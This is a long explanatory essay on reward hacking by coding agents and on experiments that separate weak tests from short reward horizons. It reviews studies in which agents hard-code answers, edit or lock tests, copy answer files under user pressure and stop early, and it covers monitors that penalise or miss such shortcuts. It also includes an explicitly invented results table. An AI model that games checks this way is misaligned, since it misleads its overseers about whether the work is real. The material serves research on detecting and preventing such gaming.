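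The usual remedy is to find something that changes later payoffs and leaves present ones alone. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) gives an example from American drug insurance. Patients paid 25 per cent of their drug costs while their total for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and then the full cost up to $5,726. Someone a little below $2,510 paid the same share for a prescription as someone at $1,000, but was closer to paying the full cost. A patient who ignored the future would cut back only after crossing $2,510, while one who looked ahead would start earlier. Because the present price hadn't changed, the earlier cutback had to be a response to the future price.

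For the invoice job, the rule means keeping today's request, files, tests and effort charges the same and changing only the follow-up. In one version the follow-up asks for the new supplier's date format. In the other it has nothing to do with dates, and both parsers do equally well on it. With sound checks, the rewards are:

| | Date follow-up: pasted | Date follow-up: shared | Unrelated follow-up: pasted | Unrelated follow-up: shared |
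|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-task agent | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Two-task agent | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Two-task agent, tripled effort | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The ordinary two-task agent shares code when the follow-up task concerns dates and pastes it when the follow-up doesn't. Only the follow-up differs, so this agent must take future work into account. The one-task agent and the two-task agent with a tripled effort penalty both paste in either case, so pasting both times doesn't show whether the cause is a short horizon or a misspecified reward.

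Comparing how often each agent pastes and shares helps tell them apart. At λ = 0.2, the agent with tripled charges pastes 1.6 times as often as it shares before the date follow-up and 20 times as often before the unrelated one. The one-task agent's ratio is 2.7 in both cases. Adding a second follow-up about dates also separates them. The agent with tripled charges then earns 0.4 by sharing and 0.0 by pasting, so it switches to sharing. The one-task agent keeps pasting however many follow-ups there are.

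An agent that doesn't respond is therefore evidence of a short horizon only if enough depended on the future. A response doesn't determine the discount factor either. In one of Abbring and Daljord's examples, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 explain the same shift in choices, because an agent that cares little about a large future difference can act like one that cares a lot about a small one. They prove that only finitely many discount factors fit, excluding values very close to 1. If the agent also gives the present extra weight relative to all later times, there are two unknown discount factors, and *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that an analyst needs at least two such variations.

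Replacing the ten tests with a sound check applies the same rule to today's payoffs.

With coding agents, the follow-up tasks have to vary during training, when the reward shapes behavior. If a user mentions next month's date formats to an agent that is already trained, the request has changed, and the agent may write a shared parser out of habit even if its training reward only ever covered the first task. Comparing agents that developers trained with different follow-ups is cleaner, though the comparison needs careful design.

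### Comments, reasoning and work logs

Besides the code, an agent leaves comments, the reasoning it writes before acting, and a log of the files it opened and the commands it ran. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, includes a patch for a task whose tests checked only that one compressed file was smaller than another. The patch cut the data to one byte less than the other file, next to the comment "Just force it to be strictly smaller if possible", and the result was no longer a valid compressed file.

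The comment makes an honest mistake unlikely, although the cut alone is already hard to explain as one. The audit rejects a patch based on a test that the correct solution passes and the patch fails, rather than on comments.

A line such as "just make the test pass" in an agent's reasoning is weaker evidence. It suggests that the agent was working towards the test. If the code also fails a sound check, the line supports the explanation that the original check was weak. But a programmer who has fixed a bug properly and has one failing test left might write the same thing. The line is also not evidence about the horizon, since weak checks favour gaming whether the horizon covers one task or several.

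When pasting the parser, both the one-task agent and the agent with the tripled effort penalty could write "copy this for now, refactor later" or "changing the existing parser would touch too many files" in their reasoning. The first remark seems to show a low weight on the future and the second a high penalty on effort. But both agents paste because, under their rewards, the gain from sharing the parser is smaller than the extra effort, and we can't infer one side of that comparison from a remark about the other.

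Training also produces the remarks. If the reward depends only on tests, it doesn't favour an accurate explanation over a plausible one, and phrases like "quick fix for now" are common in the code that models learn from. The reward horizon is a setting in the training software, which the agent may never see. An agent can also paste code without giving a reason.

The log is better evidence on the narrower question of what the agent had found before it chose. If the agent opened the existing parser, ran its tests and then pasted a copy, it knew there was an alternative. If it never searched the project, the copy may reflect poor searching, and the rewards for using a parser it never found explain little about its choice.

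An agent's stated reason is most useful for deciding what to vary next. If the agent writes that sharing code would mean editing too many files, the reviewer can give it a version of the project in which sharing means editing only one. If it pastes code just as often in that version, the number of files probably wasn't the reason.

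## Setting up the experiment and ruling out other causes

A team that controls the agent's training can vary both the quality of the check and the length of the reward horizon in one experiment. It names the shortcut and chooses a measure for it. It then trains and runs an agent for each of the four combinations of a weak or sound check with a reward horizon of one task or several, and compares the results. Some researchers have varied the check, and Farquhar and colleagues have varied the horizon, but no published study seems to have crossed the two in training. The crossed results below are invented.

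### Naming and measuring the shortcut

"Bad code" is too vague a label, because hard-coding and neglected maintainability respond to different changes. In the invoice program, the lookup table and the pasted parser should be named as separate shortcuts, and each needs its own measure.

Hard-coding widens the gap between the visible and hidden pass rates. Suppose an agent attempts 200 tasks, and 190 of its solutions pass the visible tests but only 122 of those also pass the hidden ones. The rates are 95 and 61 per cent, a gap of 34 points, or 68 solutions. Some of these are honest mistakes, such as a parser that fails on one-digit days, so someone has to read all 68 and count those that store answers. If this code audit finds 60, the hard-coding rate is 60 out of 200, or 30 per cent.

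A language model can do much of the reading if people check a sample. In *Chasing the Public Score*, a study of user pressure, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether agents had exploited answers in their workspace. It agreed with the majority of human annotators on 197 of 214 samples. Of the 17 errors, 15 were shortcuts it had missed, so using this judge alone would slightly underestimate the shortcut rate.

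You can make new hidden tests simply by changing the names in old ones. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models logic puzzles that required finding a rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Some models listed the eastbound trains by name instead. When the researchers renamed the trains but kept the colours, the rule still worked but the lists failed. For the invoice job, you can do the same by changing the invoice numbers and dates in the ten samples while keeping the format.

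Measuring neglect requires a follow-up task. The team counts only solutions that passed a reliable check on the original task, since otherwise a lookup table that fails the follow-up would count as neglect. One separate agent should do the follow-ups for all four combinations, because differences in the results might otherwise come from the agent doing the follow-up rather than the code it inherits. That agent's work also needs a reliable check.

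Some follow-up tasks are hard whatever code they start from. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* controls for this in its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, by running each follow-up twice, once on the code the project's developers left and once on the code the agent left. The benchmark contains 100 episodes of three successive changes each, from 50 Python projects. If a follow-up fails on both versions, the agent's earlier code probably isn't the reason.

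With longer chains of tasks, the team has to decide how much each task counts. *SWE-CI* (2026), a benchmark of long-term maintenance, takes a weighted average of the scores of successive versions, with weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on. γ is at least 1, and any value above 1 makes later versions count more, the reverse of a discount factor. If one agent's three versions score 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2, and another's score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, their averages are 0.60 and 0.70 at γ = 1. At γ = 2 they are 0.43 and 0.74.

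Measuring the code itself takes less work than running follow-up tasks, but it can't replace them. *SlopCodeBench* (2026), for example, measures structural erosion (how far branching logic piles up in functions that are already complex) and verbosity (copied and unnecessary lines). In *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026), agents that got feedback on complexity while they worked wrote simpler code, but it wasn't more often correct. The paper suggests that the test projects may have been too small for the benefit to show. That may be right, but until someone shows the benefit, a better complexity score is weak evidence that the next task will go well.

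### Crossing the check with the horizon

In the invoice job, the weak check is the ten visible tests, and the sound check adds hidden ones. The added tests can be wrong. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) accepts an added test only if the reference solution passes it and a known exploit fails it. The reference solution failed 61.9 per cent of the tests that language models wrote for this purpose. An agent trained on such tests would get a reward of 0 for honest work, so a fall in hard-coding might only mean that the agent had stopped solving anything.

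The audit also shows that ordinary tests can be a weak check. Of 873 solutions from the data used to train one coding model, 19.4 per cent passed their tests but behaved differently from the real fix on a case the issue describes.

No check is perfect, so it helps to know how accurate the "sound" one is. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared AI graders with the majority vote of a reference panel on medical and science questions. The weakest grader agreed with the panel 76 to 82 per cent of the time, and the strongest 92 per cent. Training with the strongest grader reduced reward hacking but didn't end it. If hard-coding stays common under the sound check, the check is the first thing to inspect.

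To isolate the effect of the horizon, all four agents should practise on the same tasks, including follow-ups, and each should start the follow-up from its own earlier code. The horizon should change only which work gets credit for the follow-up's score. With one task per episode, the score counts only for the work done on the follow-up, while with several it also counts for the first patch. Extra practice on follow-ups then can't explain a difference between the agents.

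The follow-up's check has to be as weak or as sound as today's, because following a weak first check with a sound one changes both factors at once, as in the invoice example. The penalty for effort should be the same for all four agents.

It may be worth testing more than one horizon length. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an agent optimised for a somewhat longer horizon doesn't necessarily earn more reward over the full period than one optimised for a shorter horizon. So a team that sees no effect with one follow-up can't conclude that three would have none.

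### Retraining an agent or testing a finished one

To test what causes the shortcuts, the team trains four copies of the same starting model, each with a different reward. It then gives all four the same new tasks, with the same request, files and visible tests. Apart from chance, only the training reward can explain a difference in what the copies write.

Helff and colleagues ran such an experiment, varying only the check used for the reward. They trained two identical models, one rewarded by a check on the original trains only and the other by a check with renamed trains. The first model began to list trains midway through training, and the gap between its scores on the two checks kept widening. The second model's gap stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the weak check caused the shortcut in logic puzzles, but the experiment did not test code.

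The experiment that needs no retraining changes what a finished agent is shown or told. The team can show it fifty tests instead of ten, or tell it that someone will extend the code next month. People who use a company's agent can run only this kind. But the experiment shows only what the agent responds to now. If the agent hard-codes less when it sees fifty tests, that doesn't explain how it came to hard-code with ten. If it hard-codes as much as before, the training reward may still be the cause, because agents can keep a habit that no longer earns reward. A better hidden test can't change a finished agent's behaviour, since the agent never sees the test and no longer learns from the score.

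Finished models respond to what they believe about the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved early and late in a training run without safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each on invented documents saying either that the grader rewards finishing the task or that it rewards honesty. Then they gave the copies a coding job that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when taught that the grader rewards finishing and 9 per cent when taught that it rewards honesty. The early version did so 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively.

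The difference between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 points during training, so something in the training made the model more sensitive to the grader. The cause is unknown because there was no second run with a different reward for comparison. Højmark and colleagues used fine-tuning instead of a sentence in the prompt partly because a capable model may recognise such a sentence as a test. A team that tells a finished agent about next month's follow-up runs the same risk.

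Retraining can't show how a better check affects hard-coding if the rate under the weak check is already near zero, which can happen if the agent never finds the shortcut. The research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. In its *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen models learned to reward-hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks.

### An invented result

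Suppose the four agents produce these results:

| Check | Tasks per episode | Hard-coding | Follow-up failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | One | 30% | 40% |
| Sound | One | 4% | 38% |
| Weak | Several | 33% | 36% |
| Sound | Several | 3% | 15% |

The hard-coding rates come from 200 tasks per agent. The follow-up failures come from 200 solutions per agent that passed the sound check. The agents trained on weak checks must attempt more tasks to reach 200, about 330 if 61 per cent of their solutions pass.

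With one task per episode, the better check cuts hard-coding from 30 to 4 per cent, or by 26 points. The 95 per cent interval for a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, each from n cases, is roughly

1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

on either side. Here that is 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70/200 + 0.04 × 0.96/200), or about 7 points, so the effect is 26 plus or minus 7. A longer horizon does nothing visible for hard-coding. Under weak checks the rate goes up by 3 points, plus or minus 9, and under sound checks it goes down by 1, plus or minus 4.

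With one task per episode, sound checks lower follow-up failure by only 2 points, plus or minus 10. Under sound checks, the longer horizon lowers it from 38 to 15 per cent, a drop of 23 points, plus or minus 8. Under weak checks, the longer horizon lowers it by 4 points, plus or minus 10, so it may have no effect there.

To say that the horizon helps more under sound checks, the team has to compare these two effects directly. The difference, called the interaction, is 23 − 4 = 19 points. Its interval is wider because it includes the uncertainty of all four rates:

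1.96 × √( (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.38 × 0.62 + 0.36 × 0.64 + 0.15 × 0.85)/200 ) ≈ 0.13

The interaction is 19 plus or minus 13, an interval of about 6 to 32. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many cases.

Based on these numbers, the weak check explains the hard-coding and the short horizon explains most of the neglect. As in the invoice payoffs, the longer horizon helps only when the checks are sound.

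The intervals don't account for differences in which tasks each agent solved. Agents trained on weak checks may pass the sound check mainly on easy tasks, and easy tasks may have easy follow-ups. If so, these agents' failure rates of 40 and 36 per cent would be too low. The team can check this by comparing the four agents on only the tasks they all solved.

The other problem is that the intervals account for the choice of tasks but not for random variation between training runs. If three runs with the weak check and one task gave hard-coding rates of 10, 30 and 50 per cent, the average would still be 30, but its standard error would be about 12 points, compared with 3 for one run on 200 tasks. Training several agents per combination is expensive, but with only one each, the team would learn about four particular agents and not much about the rewards.

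### Other patterns the four agents might show

If a longer horizon also cut hard-coding under weak checks, the follow-up would probably contain a better check than intended.

If the better check alone cut follow-up failure sharply, say from 40 to 20 per cent, much of the "neglect" would have been faults that today's tests could have caught. That can happen even though the team counts only solutions that passed the sound check, because a check that is sound for most inputs still misses faults on others.

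If follow-up failure fell by about 20 points under both kinds of check, the interaction would be near zero. Even the weak checks on the follow-up would then be hard enough to game that the agent has to do real work, so the team could lengthen the horizon without improving the tests first.

If the follow-up failure rate stayed near 40 per cent for all four agents, the horizon might still matter. The follow-ups may have had little to do with the earlier code, or sharing code may have taken more effort than it saved. If neither is true, the cause lies outside the reward.

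A cause that affects all four agents equally can't produce the differences between them, but it can explain the failures that remain, such as the 15 per cent of follow-ups that fail even when the agent is trained with sound checks and several tasks. Other causes are a bigger worry for anyone who can only test a finished agent, because they have no differently trained agents to compare it with.

### Inability and missing instructions

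An agent may paste a copy of a parser because it can't restructure the code safely. As a control, the experimenter can ask for the good version directly: "Write one date parser and use it in both functions." If the agent still pastes the code, or breaks the program, it probably lacks the skill, and changing the reward horizon may not help until the agent learns it.

More capable agents can take more shortcuts or fewer. *SpecBench* (2026) reports larger reward-hacking gaps in less capable models, while Chen and colleagues found that stronger agents took more shortcuts. Harder tasks can also lead to more shortcuts. In Helff and colleagues' puzzles, 458 shortcuts came from the harder half of the difficulty levels and 40 from the easier half. The four agents therefore need tasks of equal difficulty, and the results should also be reported by difficulty.

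An agent may also have had no way of knowing what the user wanted. Canedo (2026), in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to build a small task management service. In three trials the request listed only the required features, and in three it also described how the parts should fit together. All six programs offered every required function, but an AI judge scored those built without the description 5.08 out of 10 and those built with it 8.42.

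Part of this gain is trivial, because the judge marked programs down for not following a plan the agent had never seen. The score for code quality, which depends less on the plan, rose from 7.33 to 9.00. With three trials on each side, this increase is suggestive at best.

In the crossed experiment, the team can run each agent twice, once with the plain request and once with an added sentence such as "Suppliers will introduce new date formats, so keep the code easy to extend." If the added sentence removes the neglect, users have an easy fix. The reward may still be at fault, because an agent trained with a longer horizon might not have needed the sentence.

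### Habits learned from human code

Language models learn from human code, much of it copied and pasted. To measure how much the model already copies and pastes, the team runs it on the same tasks before reinforcement learning.

Suppose the starting model's code fails 39 per cent of follow-ups. The agent trained with a sound check and one task fails 38 per cent, so its training left the existing neglect in place. If the starting model had failed only 20 per cent, the one-task training would have made the neglect worse. A longer horizon is the remedy in both cases, but the short horizon caused the neglect only in the second.

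SWE-Maintain's comparison with the developers' code also provides a baseline here. If follow-ups on human code fail 35 per cent of the time, an agent whose follow-ups fail 38 per cent of the time is doing about as well as the people it learned from.

### Context lost between sessions

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. On a long job, the harness may replace earlier messages with a summary or notes. If these leave out a date parser the agent has already written, the agent can write another, which looks like neglect.

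The control keeps the code fixed and changes only the notes. The set-up in *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (2026) allows this because the agent's edits to the project persist when its messages disappear, and its notes can record why it chose a repair, which alternatives failed and which tests it still has to run. If follow-ups succeed more often when the same code comes with better notes, lost context explains some of the failures.

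*StateHarness* (2026) describes a tool that keeps up-to-date notes during long jobs on an agent's decisions, the links it finds between parts of the code, and its unfinished work. On a benchmark of linked issues, agents with the tool solved more issues and left less work unfinished, but they also broke more tests that had passed before. In some cases an agent stopped without fixing a problem that was in its notes. For the invented experiment, the simplest rule is to give the follow-up agent the code and no notes, whichever agent wrote the code.

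### Stopping early to save effort

*Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu's report from training and evaluating large coding agents, describes agents that reason about which tests the evaluation will probably run. They write a couple of easy tests of their own and declare the job done as soon as these pass. They don't hard-code answers or tamper with the tests, but they leave edge cases uncovered. Fu thinks the agent guesses what the grader will check and does just enough to satisfy it, and adds that the problem tends to get worse in larger models.

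The report gives no rates or comparison for these runs, so it is evidence that the behaviour occurs but not of what causes it. If Fu's explanation is right, a weak check often causes early stopping, so the two are not competing explanations. An agent may also stop early for the more innocent reason that it trusted a bad test. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* that the tests agents write for their own patches accept many incorrect patches.

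Fu says a "crude forced loop" helps a lot. Presumably the harness sends the agent back to work when it tries to finish. This also works as a control, because every agent gets the same number of extra steps and no new information. If the agent then replaces the pasted parser with a shared one, it could do better and had stopped too soon. If it spends the extra steps polishing the two copies, stopping early wasn't the reason for the shortcut.

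The team should also record how often each of the four agents finishes early. Yao and colleagues, in their work on predicting rewards before a run ends, found that the agent submitted within its first 40 turns in 27.1 per cent of runs with their training method and 32.7 per cent with a test-based reward. If the four agents in the crossed experiment finish early equally often but differ in how much they hard-code, finishing early can't explain the difference.

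More thinking time is not a good substitute for the forced loop. When Helff and colleagues raised GPT-5 mini's reasoning effort from low to medium to high, the number of shortcuts rose from 0 to 32 to 84. Saving effort can't easily explain this increase, and a model with more time may just be better at finding the shortcut.

### Pressure from the user

Users often judge an agent's work by a single number and keep asking for a better one. Chen and colleagues studied how this affects agents, using 34 machine-learning tasks from public competitions. In each task, the agent had to improve a prediction program. The agent's workspace contained an evaluation file with the correct answers used to calculate the public score. A second set of answers, used for the private score, stayed hidden. After each round, a simulated user reported the public score and asked for a higher one, for up to 30 rounds.

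The researchers ran 13 agents three times on each of 34 tasks, 1,326 runs in all. They found shortcuts in 403 runs (the paper's conclusion gives 462) and in every task. The agents usually copied the answers from the file or trained their programs on them. On a task about old Japanese script, Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect public score of 1.00 and a private score of 0.00.

To isolate the pressure, the researchers varied the user's tone with four agents on three tasks.

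| Pressure | Example | Runs with a shortcut by round 5 | Average round of first shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | "Nice improvement." | 25.0% | 19.67 |
| Medium | "Better, but keep going." | 58.3% | 8.17 |
| High | "This still is not enough!!!" | 75.0% | 4.08 |
| Abusive | Swearing at the agent | 41.7% | 12.17 |

Each row is based on only 12 runs. The share of runs with an early shortcut rises by 50 percentage points (plus or minus 35, by the interval formula) from low to high pressure, so pressure very likely matters. It then falls by 33 points (plus or minus 37) from high to abusive pressure, which could be chance.

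An instruction had an even larger effect than the tone. When the user pressed for a better score, every run contained a shortcut. Under the same pressure, a reminder that the file was a held-out test set lowered this to 75 per cent, and an explicit ban on using its answers lowered it to 8.3 per cent, or one run in twelve. So the agents could work honestly under pressure. But they had already been trained, and the answers were in the workspace at every level of pressure, so although the study shows what triggers the shortcut, it doesn't show which training reward taught it.

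In the crossed experiment, the team should give all four agents the same neutral request once, without reporting a score. The team can then repeat the tasks with an insistent user. If hard-coding rises from 30 to 60 per cent in the agent trained on weak checks and from 4 to 5 per cent in the one trained on sound checks, pressure amplifies a shortcut the agent learned from the weak checks. If it rises by 30 percentage points in both, pressure can produce the shortcut in an agent whose training never rewarded it.

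## Better checks in the same episode: what happens to hard-coding

If a weak check causes hard-coding, a better check should reduce it even when the episode still ends with the same task. Most relevant studies change the tests a trained agent sees or the instructions around them, so they show what triggers a shortcut the agent has already learned. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team also changed the reward during training, which comes closer to showing why an agent learns the shortcut.

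### Tests that contradict the request

Counting hard-coded solutions normally requires reading code. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by making every honest solution fail. It uses 103 contest problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 bug reports on open-source Python projects from SWE-bench.

A language model altered the tests of each task in two ways. In the one-off version, a single test expects a wrong answer. In the invoice job, this would be a sample test that expects 18 November for an invoice dated 17/11/2025. In the conflicting version, the correct test stays and a second test expects a different answer for the same input. No program that follows the request can pass either version, so the pass rate measures how often the agent cheats.

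For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers ran the altered tests on both the original repair and the unrepaired project, and threw out any task if either passed. That removed 8.8 per cent of the one-off versions and 3.4 per cent of the conflicting ones.

The agents could read and edit the tests and had several attempts, with feedback on what failed. Their instructions told them to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test looked wrong. GPT-5 still cheated on 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated on 54 per cent, Claude Opus 4.1 on 50 per cent and o3 on 49 per cent, and the eight models averaged 38 per cent. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated more than Opus 4.1 or Sonnet 4. The agents cheated much less on contest problems, and GPT-5 did so on only 2.9 per cent of the one-off versions.

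Only some of this cheating is hard-coding. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79 per cent of their cheating runs. OpenAI's models used a wider mix of methods. Some of their solutions were hard-coded to recognise the test and return the expected result. Others changed what counts as equal, or made the same call return different results at different times.

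*EvilGenie* objects that correcting a wrong test is arguably what a good programmer should do. That is fair in general, but these agents had explicit instructions to report a bad test, not change it. A more serious limit is that only a shortcut can pass the altered tests. The cheating rates therefore measure how readily an agent puts the tests above the request when it can't satisfy both, not how often it hard-codes when honest work would also pass.

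### Hiding the tests, locking them and changing the prompt

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell to nearly zero. This follows partly from the setup, because an agent that can't see an altered test would have to guess the wrong answer it requires. Hiding the tests also lowered the agents' scores on the original, solvable tasks. Visible tests also help an honest agent, for example by showing the exact form a result should take.

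Locking the tests was a compromise that let agents read them but undid any edits at scoring. Scores on the solvable tasks recovered, and cheating fell most for models such as Opus 4.1 that mainly edited tests. Locking didn't stop agents from writing code tailored to the tests they could read. To guard against hard-coding, some of the tests that decide the score must be hidden from the agent.

The wording of the request mattered as much as access to the tests. The researchers compared four prompts on the conflicting contest problems. The loosest asked the agent to follow the specification and pass all tests, and the next left out the request to pass the tests. GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85 per cent of the time under both. The strictest prompt told the agent to stop if it found a flawed test and not to shape the code around it, which cut the rate to 1 per cent for GPT-5 and 33 per cent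 for o3. Performance on the original problems did not differ significantly across the four prompts.

On SWE-bench the prompt had less effect. Replacing the strict prompt with a looser one raised GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 66 per cent and Opus 4.1's from 50 to 55 per cent. Letting agents end the run by flagging the task for a human had a larger effect, cutting GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent, though Opus 4.1's changed much less. Letting agents resubmit after a failure raised the average pass rate on solvable tasks from 80 to 83 per cent, but it also raised the cheating rate on conflicting tasks from 33 to 38 per cent.

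Every episode was one task long, so the horizon can't explain any of these differences. Unlike the original request, the strict prompt and the way out both make clear what to do when the tests and the description disagree.

### How often agents hard-code when honest work can pass

*EvilGenie* covers the more ordinary case with 154 hard contest problems, most of them solvable. The agent could read and edit the test script and most of the test cases, which were in its folder. The researchers withheld 30 per cent of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent.

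Nine of the problems had faulty tests, which either accepted only one of several valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. Hard-coding was far more common on these ambiguous problems.

| Agent | Hard-coded, 145 clear problems | Heuristic, 145 clear problems | Hard-coded, 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 0.7% | 0.7% | 44.4% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | 2.1% | 20.7% | 33.3% |
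| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0% | 0% | 22.2% |

The last column covers four, three and two problems, so the order of the agents there means little. The jump from the clear problems to the ambiguous ones is too large to be chance. This jump suggests that a check can encourage hard-coding by rejecting correct work as well as by accepting bad work. If honest answers fail, copying the expected output may be the only way to pass. A sound check can still have this fault, so a team that tightens its tests should also confirm that different correct solutions pass them.

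A heuristic solution handles some inputs properly and guesses the rest. One that Claude Code wrote tried every possibility for small inputs and always printed 0 for large ones. This isn't quite hard-coding, but it exploits the same weakness, since the guess only has to be right for the tested inputs.

Hidden tests were better at catching hard-coding than at catching heuristics. Across all three agents, 14 solutions passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. The researchers read these solutions and classified seven as reward hacks, three as heuristics and four as honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. No hard-coded solution to a clear problem passed the hidden tests, but three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions did.

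Anthropic has reported a similar measure in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. According to *EvilGenie*, Claude Sonnet 4 failed the hidden tests 5 per cent of the time and Sonnet 4.5 failed them 1 per cent of the time, on coding tasks that Anthropic chose because they invite reward hacking. Anthropic hadn't released the tasks, so outsiders couldn't check these numbers.

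Newer models still take shortcuts. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs (14.1 per cent), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 per cent and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. These were cybersecurity exercises, where cheating meant departing from the intended route or breaking a rule, so the rates aren't comparable with hard-coding rates on programming tasks.

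### Larger programs and weaker models

In *SpecBench*, agents build whole programs from a written specification. The 30 tasks range from a text parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine the same features as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables, group rows and filter them in separate queries, while a hidden test would do all three in one query. *SpecBench* measures reward hacking as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate. Each task has a reference solution that passes every test in both suites, so a gap of zero is always possible.

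The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, regardless of model or program size. Their hidden pass rates were lower and varied much more, and the gap between visible and hidden pass rates grew with program size. At the 90th percentile, which only one run in ten exceeded, the gap grew by about 27 points (28 in the paper's abstract) for every tenfold increase in the length of the model solution. Program size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The worst gap was 21 points in tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points in those over 25,000 lines.

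The larger tasks are "long-horizon" only in length. Every run ends with one score, so the growing gap isn't evidence that a short reward horizon causes shortcuts. The gap more likely grows because the visible tests cover only individual features, and the number of possible feature combinations grows much faster than the number of features.

Weaker models, as measured by a general-knowledge exam, had larger gaps between their visible and hidden test scores. This casts doubt on the claim that the gap measures reward hacking, because combining features is harder than building them one at a time, and an agent may fail the hidden tests because it can't combine them. When the researchers read the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. Far more often, the agent had written separate code for each feature, and the pieces couldn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only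 35 per cent of the hidden ones, and the researchers say the agent that wrote it wasn't deliberately hacking.

On Zhong and colleagues' impossible tasks, by contrast, the stronger models generally cheated more. The two findings are compatible because a strong model is better both at doing the work honestly when that is possible and at finding a way past the test when it isn't.

*SpecBench* describes a clear case of hard-coding. An agent asked to write a compiler produced a program that recognised the test programs and returned stored results. This program passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The search software kept whichever version did best on the visible tests, so it kept the hard-coded one. If it had ranked the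 versions by the hidden tests, it would have kept the real compiler.

### Showing the agent better tests

In another comparison, the same study changed only the visible tests. The agents saw the usual single-feature tests, those tests plus some that combine features, or a full set about as hard as the hidden suite.

On the database task, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points when the agent could see tests of combined features. On the compiler task it grew by 25 points, and on several others it hardly changed. The researchers think extra tests help an agent that can combine the features but had no reason to. The tests can't help an agent that lacks this ability, and may hurt if it has to satisfy many conflicting demands in tightly connected code.

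This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The database task has only 11 hidden tests, so a drop of 26 points is about three tests. The agent could also see the extra tests, and an agent can hard-code any test it can read. The experiment therefore shows what happens when an agent gets better feedback, but not what happens when its final score depends on better tests that it can't see.

A program that passes a large test suite can still fail many hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler under human supervision, and the developer used a public suite of more than 900 programs to guide the work. The finished compiler passes all of them, but on the *SpecBench* compiler task it passed 97.8 per cent of the visible tests and 83.3 per cent of the hidden ones. That gap of 14.5 points is smaller than the median gap of 55 points for agents working alone on the task.

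The comparison favours the supervised compiler, because about half the hidden tests came from the suite its developer had used. Nearly all its remaining failures involved invalid programs that it accepted but should have rejected. The public suite contained only valid programs, so it couldn't expose this problem. Some of the missing checks could be tested with a one-line program, such as one that defines the same variable twice.

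### Changing the reward during training

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team separately tested two ways to improve the reward for coding tasks. The first was to filter the training tasks, using a language model to judge whether each task's instructions were clear and whether its tests matched them. Human reviewers agreed with about three quarters of the mismatches it flagged. Training on the filtered tasks gave better scores on two variants of SWE-bench and about the same on a third. The team didn't report how filtering affected the rate of shortcuts.

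The other change was a monitor that read the record of each attempt, including the commands the agent ran, the files it opened and its network use. The agent lost reward if the monitor found signs of a shortcut, such as searching for the published fix. A reviewing model regularly checked new attempts for shortcuts the monitor didn't yet recognise, and the team added them to the monitor's list.

The team trained one model with the monitor and one without, then tested both on three variants of SWE-bench. The averages are below, and the last row is the sum of the first two.

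| Share of all attempts | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, flagged as a shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests, not flagged | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests, total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The monitor lowered the model's test pass rate by nearly eight points, but raised it by 20 points when flagged attempts are left out. During training without the monitor, the pass rate could stay high while the share of unflagged passes collapsed, so a team that watched only the pass rate would have missed the collapse.

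The monitor that supplied the penalty also counted the shortcuts, so a model that had learned shortcuts the monitor couldn't recognise would appear not to take them. Some independent evidence suggests this is a real risk. Zhong and colleagues tested language models as monitors on runs known to involve cheating. The monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on contest problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on SWE-bench tasks. They accepted some bad solutions because the agent gave a plausible reason, such as compatibility with older versions. The Qwen monitor is a different system with more information about the agent's actions, so its error rate could be lower.

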